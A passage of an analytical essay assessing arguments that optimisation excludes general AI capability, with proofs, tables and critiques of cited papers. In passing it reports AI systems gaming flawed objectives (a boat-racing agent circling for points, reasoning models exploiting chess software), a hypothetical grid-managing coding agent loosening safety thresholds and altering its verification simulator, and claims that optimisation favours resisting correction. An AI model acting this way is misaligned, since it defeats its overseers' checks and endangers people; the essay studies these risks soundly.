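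The argument about exploding possibilities rules out only perfect optimisation, which almost no task allows. Heylighen points out that even an optimal 500-word reply to a prompt is physically uncomputable, yet language models write good ones. An agent with a single goal could also settle for good plans, and could rely on habits and rules of thumb because they raise its expected score. If such an agent's goal still counts as "rigid", then a rigid goal is compatible with flexibility; otherwise, the argument applies only to agents that evaluate every option, which nobody can build. Language models are also awkward evidence against optimisation, because their flexibility comes from training that optimises the prediction of text.

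Myshko relies on a definition instead. The paper proposes an "Ontological Test Suite", a set of criteria that can rule systems out but can never confirm that one is intelligent. Myshko defines intelligence as the impossibility of final stabilisation, which excludes any system that settles permanently at an optimum. This exclusion follows from the definition alone, so it gives no reason to accept the definition. It also doesn't cover optimisers whose best action keeps changing, such as a program that sets prices in a market.

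The most detailed incompatibility argument concerns norms rather than general capability. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that a system governed by norms needs boundaries that it never trades against other values, and a mechanism that stops it when a boundary is under threat, without first calculating whether stopping is worthwhile. Sarma defines "Constitutive Optimization" as a design in which maximising an objective determines every internal change and output. Such a design puts all values on one scale and never stops maximising, so it cannot meet either requirement.

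Someone could try to adapt this argument to generality, but the new version would still rely on the weakest premise, that real systems fit the definition. Sarma applies the argument to language models trained with human feedback, but Maier and colleagues show that trained models do not exactly maximise their training objective. A model in use computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and developers can add a separate program that stops the model under fixed conditions.

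Okamoto (2024), in *AI Alignment and Constitution*, proposed an "Optimization Prohibition Theorem" to warn against building generally capable AI systems that optimise. The proof assumes several very powerful general AI systems whose targets cannot all be met. Each has the resources to pursue its own target by any means, so they obstruct one another, and their conflict harms people. The theorem therefore assumes that a system can be both an optimiser and generally capable.

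According to one thermodynamic argument, extreme optimisers could not last. The argument treats a mind as a store of information that breaks down if its structure decays faster than computing resources produce useful structure. It depends on the claim that extreme goals make decay outpace production before the system becomes dangerous. This does not follow from the definitions of the two rates, and researchers have no agreed way to measure either rate in an AI system. Other impossibility arguments, such as *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, are about algorithms in general, whether or not they optimise.

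### A reconstruction of the strongest proof

Standard results in probability theory provide a better argument than any of these. The proof below is a reconstruction that none of the writers above gives in this form.

Let p₀ be the default distribution, the chance of each outcome without optimisation. Let u(x) be the score that the objective gives to outcome x, and let b be the strength of optimisation, which is zero or more. The optimised distribution is:

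$$p_b(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{b\,u(x)}}{Z(b)}, \qquad Z(b) = \sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{b\,u(x)}$$

Z(b) makes the probabilities add up to 1. When b is 0, the outcomes follow the default. Each extra point of score multiplies an outcome's weight by e^b, so a larger b moves probability towards the best outcomes.

This formula is a natural choice because it gives the best trade-off between a high average score and a small departure from the default: p_b is the distribution that maximises (b × average score) − (divergence from p₀). Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use the same trade-off to model an AI system with limited capabilities, and interpret the equivalent of b as "optimization pressure".

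The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$D(b) = \sum_x p_b(x)\ln\frac{p_b(x)}{p_0(x)} = b\,\mathbb{E}_b[u] - \ln Z(b)$$

𝔼_b[u] is the average score under p_b. As b increases, ln Z(b) grows at the rate 𝔼_b[u], and 𝔼_b[u] grows at the rate Var_b(u), the variance of the score. Differentiating D(b) therefore gives:

$$\frac{dD}{db} = \mathbb{E}_b[u] + b\,\text{Var}_b(u) - \mathbb{E}_b[u] = b\,\text{Var}_b(u)$$

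A variance is never negative, so stronger optimisation never moves the outcomes back towards the default. The divergence keeps growing as long as the possible outcomes have different scores.

If n outcomes are equally likely by default, the divergence equals ln n minus the entropy of the outcomes, so entropy falls by exactly as much as the divergence grows. Suppose the five endings A to E are equally likely by default and the objective scores them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table gives the results in bits, obtained by dividing by ln 2.

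| Strength b | Chance of the best ending | Average score | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from default (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.00 | 2.32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 2.91 | 2.01 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 64% | 3.45 | 1.44 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 86% | 3.84 | 0.66 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 95% | 3.95 | 0.30 | 2.02 |

This proves the first step of the argument, that optimisation concentrates outcomes, when the default is even. With an uneven default, the divergence still grows but the entropy can rise. Suppose that by default the agent goes to A, the worst ending, 96% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.32 bits. At b = 1, the agent goes to A only 53% of the time and to E 30% of the time, and the entropy is 1.64 bits. Similarly, someone who stays at home almost every evening out of habit may go to more places once they start looking for a good evening out. If b keeps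 increasing, the entropy eventually falls again, because nearly all the probability moves to E.

### From a narrow spread to a loss of generality

The proof so far does not define generality. The quickest way to reach the conclusion is to define it as the entropy of a system's outcomes. If all outcomes are equally likely by default, more optimisation then always means less generality, and a perfect optimiser with a single best outcome has none.

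Under that definition, a roulette wheel with 37 numbers, which has an outcome entropy of 5.2 bits, would be more than twice as general as any agent in the five-ending example. Definitions based on goals avoid this strange result. *Subjective functions* (2025), a paper on agents that choose their own goals, reports the view that general intelligence requires broad coverage of the space of goals.

The same formula shows how far apart the two definitions are. Suppose each of the five endings is equally likely to be the goal, and the agent learns which one it is before it moves. The requested ending scores 1 and the others score 0. With an even default, the chance of reaching the requested ending is:

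$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{e^b}{e^b + 4}$$

| Strength b | Entropy for each request (bits) | Entropy over all requests (bits) | Chance of reaching the requested ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.16 | 2.32 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 2.32 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 2.32 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 2.32 | 97% |

At b = 0, the agent chooses its ending at random and reaches the requested one a fifth of the time. As b grows without limit, it becomes a perfect goal-conditioned policy that always reaches whichever of the five endings is requested. Optimisation narrows the outcomes for each request, as the proof predicts. This makes the agent reliable, and the outcomes across all requests remain as varied as before.

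Mutual information, the quantity behind empowerment, expresses the same point. For a goal G and an outcome X, it is:

$$I(G;X) = H(X) - H(X \mid G)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy over all requests, which stays at 2.32 bits. The second is the entropy for each request, which optimisation reduces. The information therefore rises with b, from 0 for the random agent to 1.34 bits at b = 3 and 2.32 bits for a perfect policy. A responsive agent needs outcomes that vary across goals but are predictable for each goal, and a single figure for outcome spread combines these two kinds of variation.

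This agent can have a single objective that never changes, which is to score 1 if the ending matches the request and 0 if it does not. That answers a defender of the proof who objects that the agent is really five narrow optimisers in one program. The request is part of the agent's situation, like the position of a wall, so a fixed objective does not imply a fixed outcome. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence has the same structure.

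### When optimisation does remove options

The best defence of the incompatibility claim is that the counterexample covers only one request. Because the endings are final, an agent that has reached A can fulfil a second request only if that request is also for A, so its chance of success falls from 100% to 20%. A system that made many such irreversible choices would become less and less capable.

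The random mover also ends up stuck, so losing options counts against optimisation only if optimisers lose more of them than other agents do, and whether they do depends on the goal.

In a hallway with six doors, five lead to rooms the agent can leave, and the sixth leads to a room that locks behind it. An agent that picks a door at random has a 42% chance of locking itself in within three attempts. An optimiser goes straight to the room that contains its goal, so it is certain to lock itself in if that is the sixth room and never does otherwise. If the goal is equally likely to be in any of the six rooms, optimisers lock themselves in 17% of the time, less than half as often as the random agent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a more general result by Turner and colleagues, who proved that, under certain conditions, acts that preserve options tend to be optimal.

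The reply is correct under the following conditions:

- The goal is permanent, or the agent acts as if it were.
- The act with the highest score closes off other outcomes.
- Neither the agent nor anyone else can undo the act.
- The agent expects the closed options to be worth less than it would cost to keep them.
- The tasks used to judge generality include some that need those options.

Several of these can fail for software. If engineers specialise a model and find that it has lost other abilities, they can restore a saved copy, but this will not bring back a factory they demolished on the model's advice.

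*The Brittle Superintelligence*, an online essay, tries to show that a pure optimiser will always end up giving up its options. It compares AI systems with scientific communities as the historian Thomas Kuhn described them, in which success within one framework makes other frameworks seem a waste of effort. Its formal sketch uses these terms:

- u is the agent's uncertainty about its environment. (In the reconstruction, u stands for the objective.)
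- B(u) is the expected benefit of exploration at that level of uncertainty.
- Cₑ is the constant cost of exploring and of maintaining a variety of methods.

The agent keeps exploring while the benefit of exploration, B(u), is greater than its cost, Cₑ. As the agent succeeds, its model of the world improves and its uncertainty, u, falls towards zero. B(u) falls too, and once it is less than Cₑ, the agent stops exploring and discards its alternative methods. If the world later changes in a way its model did not allow for, the agent has no other methods to use.

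The decision rule is sound, but the essay's example contradicts its conclusion. Option A is a certain gain of 10⁵⁰ paperclips, and option B is a search for unknown methods with a 0.01% chance of gaining 10¹⁰⁰. According to the essay, A wins "under any reasonable discounting", but the expected gain from B is 10⁹⁶ paperclips, which is 10⁴⁶ times the gain from A. At a discount rate of 1% a year, B would still be better if its paperclips arrived 10,000 years after A's. An agent that valued every tenfold increase equally would choose A, but that agent is not simply maximising paperclips.

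The step from success to certainty is also doubtful, because an agent that has learned its present environment well may still know that environments change. Suppose it earns 100 units a year and uses 1 of them to maintain alternative methods. If each year there is a 2% chance of a change that would make it lose the whole year's earnings unless it had alternatives, keeping them saves an average of 2 units a year, which is more than the 1 unit they use. Improving its model of current conditions does not reduce the 2% chance of change.

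*The Brittle Superintelligence* replies that nobody can calculate the value of discovering a concept they do not yet have, as a physicist who knew only Newton's theory could not have calculated the value of quantum mechanics. This is true of particular discoveries, but an agent can still estimate how often surprises occur. It could draw on the essay's own examples, which include the collapse of Kodak's film business, Nokia's loss of the mobile phone market and the Irish potato famine. An optimiser that knew this history would have a reason to spend resources on alternatives, even without knowing what the next surprise would be.

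Information is also a special case because it adds to an agent's choices. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that free information never removes an option, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. The statistician I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Real information is rarely free, so an optimiser may reasonably stop looking for it at some point, but the proof requires the stronger claim that it will stop too early.

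The essay considers several ways of avoiding the trap and rejects them all. One is to give the agent an objective that is 90% paperclips and 10% exploration, but the essay argues that the agent would then become too confident about how to maximise that combination. However, an objective that directly rewards exploration gives it a minimum benefit, and if that minimum exceeds the cost, the agent never stops exploring under the decision rule. The essay also lists results that would prove it wrong, including a demonstration that a pure optimiser can keep exploring as its uncertainty approaches zero. No such demonstration is possible under the essay's own definitions, because they make the benefit of exploring approach zero while the cost stays the same.

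Even if the whole argument were correct, it would not show that optimisation is incompatible with general capability. The essay allows that an optimiser could become a superintelligence and dismantle Earth's biosphere before its rigidity destroyed it. Such a system would be very capable at many different tasks for some time. The essay also makes a prediction that is easier to test, that intensive training on a narrow objective will reduce the number of different strategies a language model tries. In its invented example, a model's solutions to a coding problem go from a 70/20/8/2 split among four approaches to a 98/2 split between two, which lowers the entropy from 1.23 to 0.14 bits.

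### What each assumption contributes

The reconstruction and the reply about lost options depend on different assumptions, and dropping any one of them changes the result.

| Assumption | What it contributes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Even default | Any optimisation lowers entropy | Outcomes still move away from the default, but entropy may rise at first |
| Unique optimum | Entropy approaches zero under strong optimisation | Variety remains among the best outcomes; three equally good endings leave 1.58 bits |
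| Fixed goal | The same outcome is always best | One policy can produce a different outcome for each request |
| Irreversibility | Reaching one outcome makes others impossible | The agent can go back and pursue another goal |
| No value on information | The agent has no reason to explore or keep alternatives | It continues while the expected benefit is greater than the cost |
| Generality as outcome spread | Lower entropy means less generality | The proof leads to no conclusion about generality |

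The first and last assumptions are enough to show that optimisation reduces generality. If the optimum is also assumed to be unique, generality falls to zero in the limit. This version of the argument does not need irreversibility, because it concerns what the system does rather than what it could do. However, it relies on a definition of generality that very few people would accept.

The version based on lost options can use an ordinary definition of generality, such as success over a wide range of goals, but it requires a fixed goal, irreversible acts and an agent that undervalues information or future requests. Whether these conditions hold depends on the system and its surroundings, so the result applies to only some optimisers. A mining program that may dig anywhere and will never receive another instruction could meet all these conditions. An assistant that expects a new request every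 few minutes does not have a fixed goal in the required sense, and it has good reason to keep its options open.

Whether a goal has a unique optimum has little to do with whether the system pursuing it has other abilities. In chess, for example, many different final positions count as a win, and designers can narrow the outcomes by adding tie-breaking preferences, such as winning in the fewest moves. The number of winning positions that remain has little bearing on whether the player can also translate a letter.

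### The case for a limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues also use mathematical results to warn against strong optimisation, but they do not claim that it excludes generality. Their concern is that the objective in use, M, is never exactly what the developers want, G. The difference between the two is:

$$\xi = M - G$$

Their paper draws on work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka that studies what happens to G as selection for M becomes stricter. Suppose that training retains only the models in the top fraction α by their score on M. The quantity of interest is the correlation between M and G among those models:

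$$\rho_\alpha = \text{corr}\left(M, G \mid M \text{ is in the top fraction } \alpha\right)$$

As α approaches zero, the result depends mainly on whether extreme values are more common in G or in the error ξ. If they are more common in G, a very high score usually means a very good model, and optimisation remains useful. If extreme errors are more common, the correlation may fall to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, or become negative, which makes it harmful. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case "strong Goodhart", after Goodhart's law.

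Suppose a company tests 1,000 programs. For 990 of them, the test score equals their real quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The other ten have a real quality of 0 but score 50 by exploiting a flaw in the test. The average quality is about 5. Keeping the 500 highest-scoring programs raises it to about 7.4, but keeping only the top ten reduces it to 0, because all ten exploit the flaw.

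Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are too complex to write down in full, so errors can grow in many directions that the objective does not constrain. Developers also cannot find the breaking point in advance, because that would require an exact description of G. Their examples of systems that exploited such errors include an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to go in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Reasoning models told to win against a chess program often exploited flaws in the software once they predicted that they could not win by legal play.

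This argument can't rule out the useful case if nobody can know how extreme errors are distributed. The mathematical results also cover only particular families of distributions. Calling the harmful case the default is therefore a judgement about how complex objectives usually go wrong, though the examples give it some support.

Contrary to the incompatibility claim, Maier and colleagues expect strong optimisation and general ability to occur together, and they therefore fear a loss of human control. They hold that optimising for performance, generality and autonomy favours behaviour that increases what a system can reach, such as acquiring resources, improving its own abilities and resisting correction. This danger would be much smaller if optimisation made systems incapable outside a narrow range. They recommend limiting optimisation, which developers could do by stopping training early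 or by restricting the complexity of what a model can represent.

Marklund and colleagues reach a similar recommendation with theorems about fixed objectives. In their model, an agent knows its environment and maximises an objective r̂ that only approximates the designer's true preferences r*. Simple or random behaviour is safe in this model, because causing a catastrophe takes competence. In one example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and has an objective based on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

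Their first theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; D_{\text{KL}}\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

V† is the lowest average reward that counts as safe. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. Bern(p) is the distribution of an event with probability p. p_att(o) is the chance that a capable agent could bring about outcome o if it tried, averaged over possible environments. The fraction in front uses the outcome with the highest p_att(o).

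If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome also has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a safe objective needs at least 2.3 million bits of information about the designer's preferences. Marklund and colleagues expect the realistic requirement to be far higher, because specifying even one detailed outcome might take terabytes. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which is unfavourable to systems that learn general patterns. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe objective can still need just as much information.

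They also proved what they call "Goldilocks' Law". It uses the exponential form from the reconstruction, with the best policies available to an uninformed agent as the default. However little information the designer can provide, some objective and some positive amount of optimisation pressure will give a better result than those default policies, unless the policies all perform equally well in every case. The theorem guarantees that a useful amount of optimisation exists but gives no method for finding it.

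## Arguments from learning theory and computability

Another group of arguments holds that no learner, or no computer program, can succeed at every possible problem. These arguments do not depend on a system losing its options. If they are right, they limit all systems, including optimisers, so they support the claim that optimisation excludes generality only if some step in the proof applies to optimisers and not to other systems.

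### The no free lunch theorem

A learner has to use the cases it has seen to make predictions about cases it has not seen. According to the no free lunch theorem, all methods of doing this have the same average accuracy on unseen cases if every possible problem counts equally.

The smallest example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with a label of 0 or 1, so there are four possible problems. The learner sees the label of x₁ and predicts the label of x₂. It has four possible rules: repeat the label it saw, give the opposite label, always predict 0, or always predict 1.

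| Labels of x₁ and x₂ | Repeat | Opposite | Always 0 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 0, 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 1, 0 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 1, 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Each rule is right for two problems out of four. Whatever label the learner sees, exactly two problems fit it, and they give x₂ opposite labels, so any prediction is right for exactly one of them. Choosing between the rules at random is also right half the time on average. The same proof works for larger cases because, for each unseen input, half of the problems that fit the observed labels give it one label and half give it the other.

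In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation, which concerns search. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each labelled 0 or 1, and the aim is to find one labelled 1. Writing the labels in order, checking x₁ first takes one step in the problems (1, 0) and (1, 1) and two steps in (0, 1). Checking x₂ first takes one step in (0, 1) and (1, 1) and two in (1, 0). Neither order finds a 1 in (0, 0), so the two orders perform equally well across the four problems.

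The tie depends on giving all four problems equal weight in the average. If x₁ and x₂ are consecutive frames of a film and the label records whether a cat is visible, the two labels will usually match. Suppose (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have a probability of 40%, and the other two problems have 10% each. The "repeat" rule is then right 80% of the time, the "opposite" rule 20%, and the two constant rules 50%. The four rules tie regardless of which input the learner sees first only when all four problems are equally likely.

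Almost all the problems in an even average are also ones that nobody would set. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ images made of 100 black or white pixels, and 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort those images into two classes. Nearly all of these classifications follow no pattern, so the only way to describe one is to list every image with its class. Brcic and Yampolskiy also list proven "free lunch" results, in which some methods outperform others, for continuous spaces and for coevolution, where candidate solutions evolve in response to one another.

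The theorem's result does not depend on whether a system optimises, even in the version about search. A trained network, a person and a random guesser all have the same average performance, so the theorem cannot show that optimisers are less general than anything else.

### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem to reject definitions of general intelligence that cover every computable task. They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better at them. For this reason they classify Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as infeasible.

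Neither argument refutes that definition. The no free lunch theorem requires all environments to have equal weight, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simpler ones. The argument about energy assumes that every task needs its own share of energy, but one method can cover many tasks. A multiplication table for all pairs of numbers up to 1,000 has a million entries, while long multiplication works for all of those pairs and infinitely many others. Legg and Hutter's formula can still rank finite systems even though, as Goldfeder and colleagues point out, none can do well in every computable environment.

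Goldfeder and colleagues also give evidence that specialists tend to outperform generalists. In biology, traits that help an organism in one niche often harm it in another. In machine learning, training a network on several tasks can cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for the network's capacity or push its parameters in conflicting directions. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, made its advances with an architecture and training designed for that task. They therefore expect that an AI system built both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry would do worse than a specialist at each.

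That is a comparison between systems, and it allows the generalist to be very good at both tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. They count it as specialisation when a model sends each query to a specialised subset of its parameters. From the outside, however, such a model is one system that handles many kinds of task, and it would count as capable of all of them under definitions based on success at goals.

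Whether humans have general intelligence is also disputed. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at a narrow set of tasks and unable to notice what they cannot do. For example, Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is weak compared with programs that are not particularly hard to write. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions.

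*General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion*, a reply to LeCun, defines universality as competence at all possible tasks, which no limited agent can have, and generality as the capacity to become competent in new domains through learning and abstraction. People have this capacity, and they extend it with proofs, symbols and tools that do not depend on intuition. On this definition, the fraction of all functions that a brain can represent matters little, because nearly all the functions it misses are patternless. The reply leaves open how to distinguish a new domain from a variation on a familiar one.

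The two sides want similar systems. Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and could also learn useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Anyone who defines generality as the ability to learn new domains would call this system general.

The arguments in this debate do not identify optimisation as the obstacle to general capability. The argument about limited energy applies to every physical system, whether or not it optimises, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that one way for AI to surpass human performance is to optimise a well-defined objective.

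### Generality relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* starts from the same theorem but concludes that the word "general" needs a fuller definition. Its definition covers an agent A, a family of tasks, a probability distribution μ over those tasks, a performance measure Π and a resource budget B. The agent must meet nine conditions, including learning within a task, transferring skills between tasks and coping with small changes. The first condition is breadth:

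$$\Pr_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here τ is a task, θ is the pass mark and δ is the proportion of tasks that the agent may fail.

The paper proves that an agent can be general under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly, with the pass mark set between its two scores. The agent is general if all the probability is on the first task, but not if it is all on the second. The claim "optimisers are not general" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which tasks count and how much.

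The paper also proves that, for a finite family of tasks, an agent's lowest possible average over all distributions equals its score on its worst task. It concludes from this that no agent can count as general under every distribution. That does not follow, because the goal-conditioned agent in the five-ending example scores 1 on all five tasks, so its average is 1 under every distribution.

Another of the paper's claims, that arbitrarily small shifts in the distribution can destroy an agent's generality, holds only for an agent that is already at its failure limit. The proof mixes a task that the agent fails into the original distribution, but it works only if the new task's share is larger than δ. Suppose an agent may fail up to 5% of its tasks and fails 1%. A new task that it always fails would have to make up just over 4% of the mixture before the agent no longer counted as general. No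 shift of less than four percentage points could have this effect, because the paper's measure of a shift limits how far the probability of failure can move.

The theorem about robustness has a similar problem. It states that an agent is not robust if some disturbance harms its performance on any positive proportion of tasks, but the paper's definition of robustness allows a certain proportion of failures. If the definition allows 5% and the disturbance harms 1%, the agent still counts as robust. The theorem is correct only when the allowance is zero.

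The paper also offers a limit on transfer. It compares an agent's average performance on n practice tasks with its expected performance on new tasks from the same distribution:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{performance on new tasks} - \text{performance on practice tasks}\right]\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

I is the information that the trained agent contains about the practice tasks, measured in nats. If I is 2 and n is 400, the expected difference is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper concludes that when I is small, good results in practice are poor evidence of transfer. The formula implies the opposite, because a small I lowers the limit on the difference and so makes practice results a better guide to new tasks. The formula also does not apply when the new tasks come from a different distribution.

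Two of the paper's points still hold after these corrections. Any claim about generality has to specify the tasks, their weights, the pass mark and the budget, and an agent that fails some tasks will lose its status as general if those tasks become common enough. The paper calls predictions of when general AI will arrive "category errors", but a forecaster can avoid this objection by specifying those four details. None of the definition's nine conditions concerns how an agent makes its choices, so being an optimiser does not disqualify it.

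### Learning human behaviour from examples

A system might be possible in principle but take too long to build. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that this is true of human-like AI. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method and has perfect data in the form of pairs of situations and human behaviours. The engineer's problem, "AI-by-Learning", is to find a program of limited size that behaves like a human slightly more often than chance would allow:

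$$P(\text{human-like behaviour}) \ge \frac{h}{m} + \epsilon(n)$$

The situations come from 𝒟, the distribution of human behaviour, and each takes up to n bits to describe. The program chooses among m possible behaviours, and humans might display h of them in a given situation. If h is two and m is eight, a random choice would be right 25% of the time. The program only has to beat chance by a small margin, ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n, and the engineer does not have to succeed every time.

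The proof uses another problem, "Perfect-vs-Chance". A solver receives examples of inputs with labels of 0 or 1 and knows that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of limited size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows unmanageably as the inputs get longer. (Intractability here rests on the usual assumption that no fast method exists for a large class of problems called NP-hard.) The argument then has four steps:

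1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and human behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples, repeat the process several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does clearly better than chance, a perfect program exists. Otherwise, none does.

This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist, and that any AI system built in the near future can only be a "decoy" that makes large errors in imitating people. They also reject modelling human abilities separately and then combining them, because doing so quickly would solve the same intractable problem.

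In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the error in the second step. 𝒟 stands for human behaviour in the description of AI-by-Learning, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. If the method has to work for every such distribution, the theorem shows only that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists already knew.

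Guerzhoy supports this diagnosis by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels of photographs in the ImageNet collection". Every mathematical step stays the same. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have learned to do it. It would also rule out learning to separate dark images from light ones, which requires only the average brightness of the pixels.

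The underlying mistake is to apply a worst-case result to a particular case. Guerzhoy compares it with SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. SAT is hard in general but easy when each condition involves only two variables, so someone has to examine a particular instance's structure to show that it is hard. Human behaviour also has structure, as when a record of people playing chess follows the rules of the game. Learning methods have *inductive biases*, built-in preferences for some patterns over others, that can suit such structure. Convolutional networks succeed with photographs partly for this reason.

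One possible defence is that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes examples as hard as those in the proof. Guerzhoy doubts this because human working memory is small. People can use pen and paper for long calculations, but learning becomes easier if the data include their written steps. If the data leave out something essential, learning may be impossible, but this tells us little about the prospects for human-like AI. For instance, no learner could predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

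Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that the real task must be harder than the task in their proof, since they gave the engineer perfect data and a very low target. Those concessions make the problem easier, but Guerzhoy points out that requiring success on every distribution may make it harder, so the result does not set a minimum difficulty for the real task. Guerzhoy has not proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, and agrees that no proof shows general AI to be inevitable.

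Even if the proof were correct, it would not show that optimisation in particular excludes general capability, because it applies to any method the engineer might use, including one that optimises nothing. The proof also tests for resemblance to people, so a system that solved a wide range of problems in ways no human would use could fail the test and still be generally capable.

### From undecidable properties to failed tasks

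Computability theory sets stricter limits, because some questions have no algorithm however much time is available. In 2025 Max Schlereth proposed a theorem called the Infinite Choice Barrier, which is supposed to show that no algorithm can be generally intelligent. Let π be a program that gives an answer to every problem x in a set X, and let Φ(x) be the best answer. The theorem states that for any ε greater than 0, there is a problem for which:

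$$\text{Loss}\left(\pi(x), \Phi(x)\right) \ge \epsilon$$

The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs do, such as "always gives an even number". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Schlereth observes that "has a loss below ε on every problem in X" is a property of this kind and therefore undecidable, and concludes that no program has it.

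That last step is mistaken because undecidability limits what algorithms can determine about programs but does not limit how well a particular program performs. For example, a one-line program can double every number correctly. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it doubles all numbers, but the one-line program still does.

The conclusion also contradicts a condition of the theorem it relies on, because Rice's theorem applies only if some program has the property. If no program had a loss below ε on every problem, an algorithm could decide whether a given program did by always answering "no".

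Schlereth assumes that X is so large that no algorithm can list its members, but this does not make the step valid. For example, no algorithm can list exactly those programs that run for ever, but a simple algorithm can count the characters in any of them. The theorem's conclusion that the loss is at least as large as any ε also cannot be true if losses range from 0 to 1 and ε is 2.

If a problem is uncomputable, such as deciding which programs eventually stop, any program that always gives an answer will be wrong at least once. This does not rule out general capability, because a program that gives one wrong answer can still be right about an enormous number of other problems. The result would separate machines from people only if people could answer every such question, and nobody has shown that they can.

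Schlereth supports the theorem with three further arguments:

- **Symbols.** An algorithm uses a finite set of symbols, so it supposedly cannot form a concept that lies outside the set. But a finite alphabet can express an unlimited number of concepts. Physicists describe relative time in the same letters that Newton used.
- **Rules.** An algorithm supposedly cannot replace its own framework of rules. But a computer with a fixed set of instructions can write and run programs that follow new rules.
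- **Extreme events.** In some distributions, extreme values are so common that the average is infinite, and Schlereth argues that prediction and learning then become impossible. But other quantities can remain well behaved. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x for every x above 1, the average is infinite, but the median is 2 and the entropy of the distribution is about 2.9 bits.

In the theorem, "optimal" describes only the standard for judging the program's answers. The program itself does not have to optimise, and the proof would apply equally to one that followed a fixed list of rules.

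### A program that a trusted system cannot verify

Self-reference can produce a sound impossibility proof, as Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, show in a paper for FORC 2026, a symposium on responsible computing. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
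- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

No system can have all three. The main proof is about checking whether programs always stop. For any system A, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, here called G, that receives another program P and a record T. G does the following:

1. It checks whether T is a valid record of A examining P and concluding that P always stops.
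2. If so, it runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns a different output from the one P gives.
3. If not, it stops at once.

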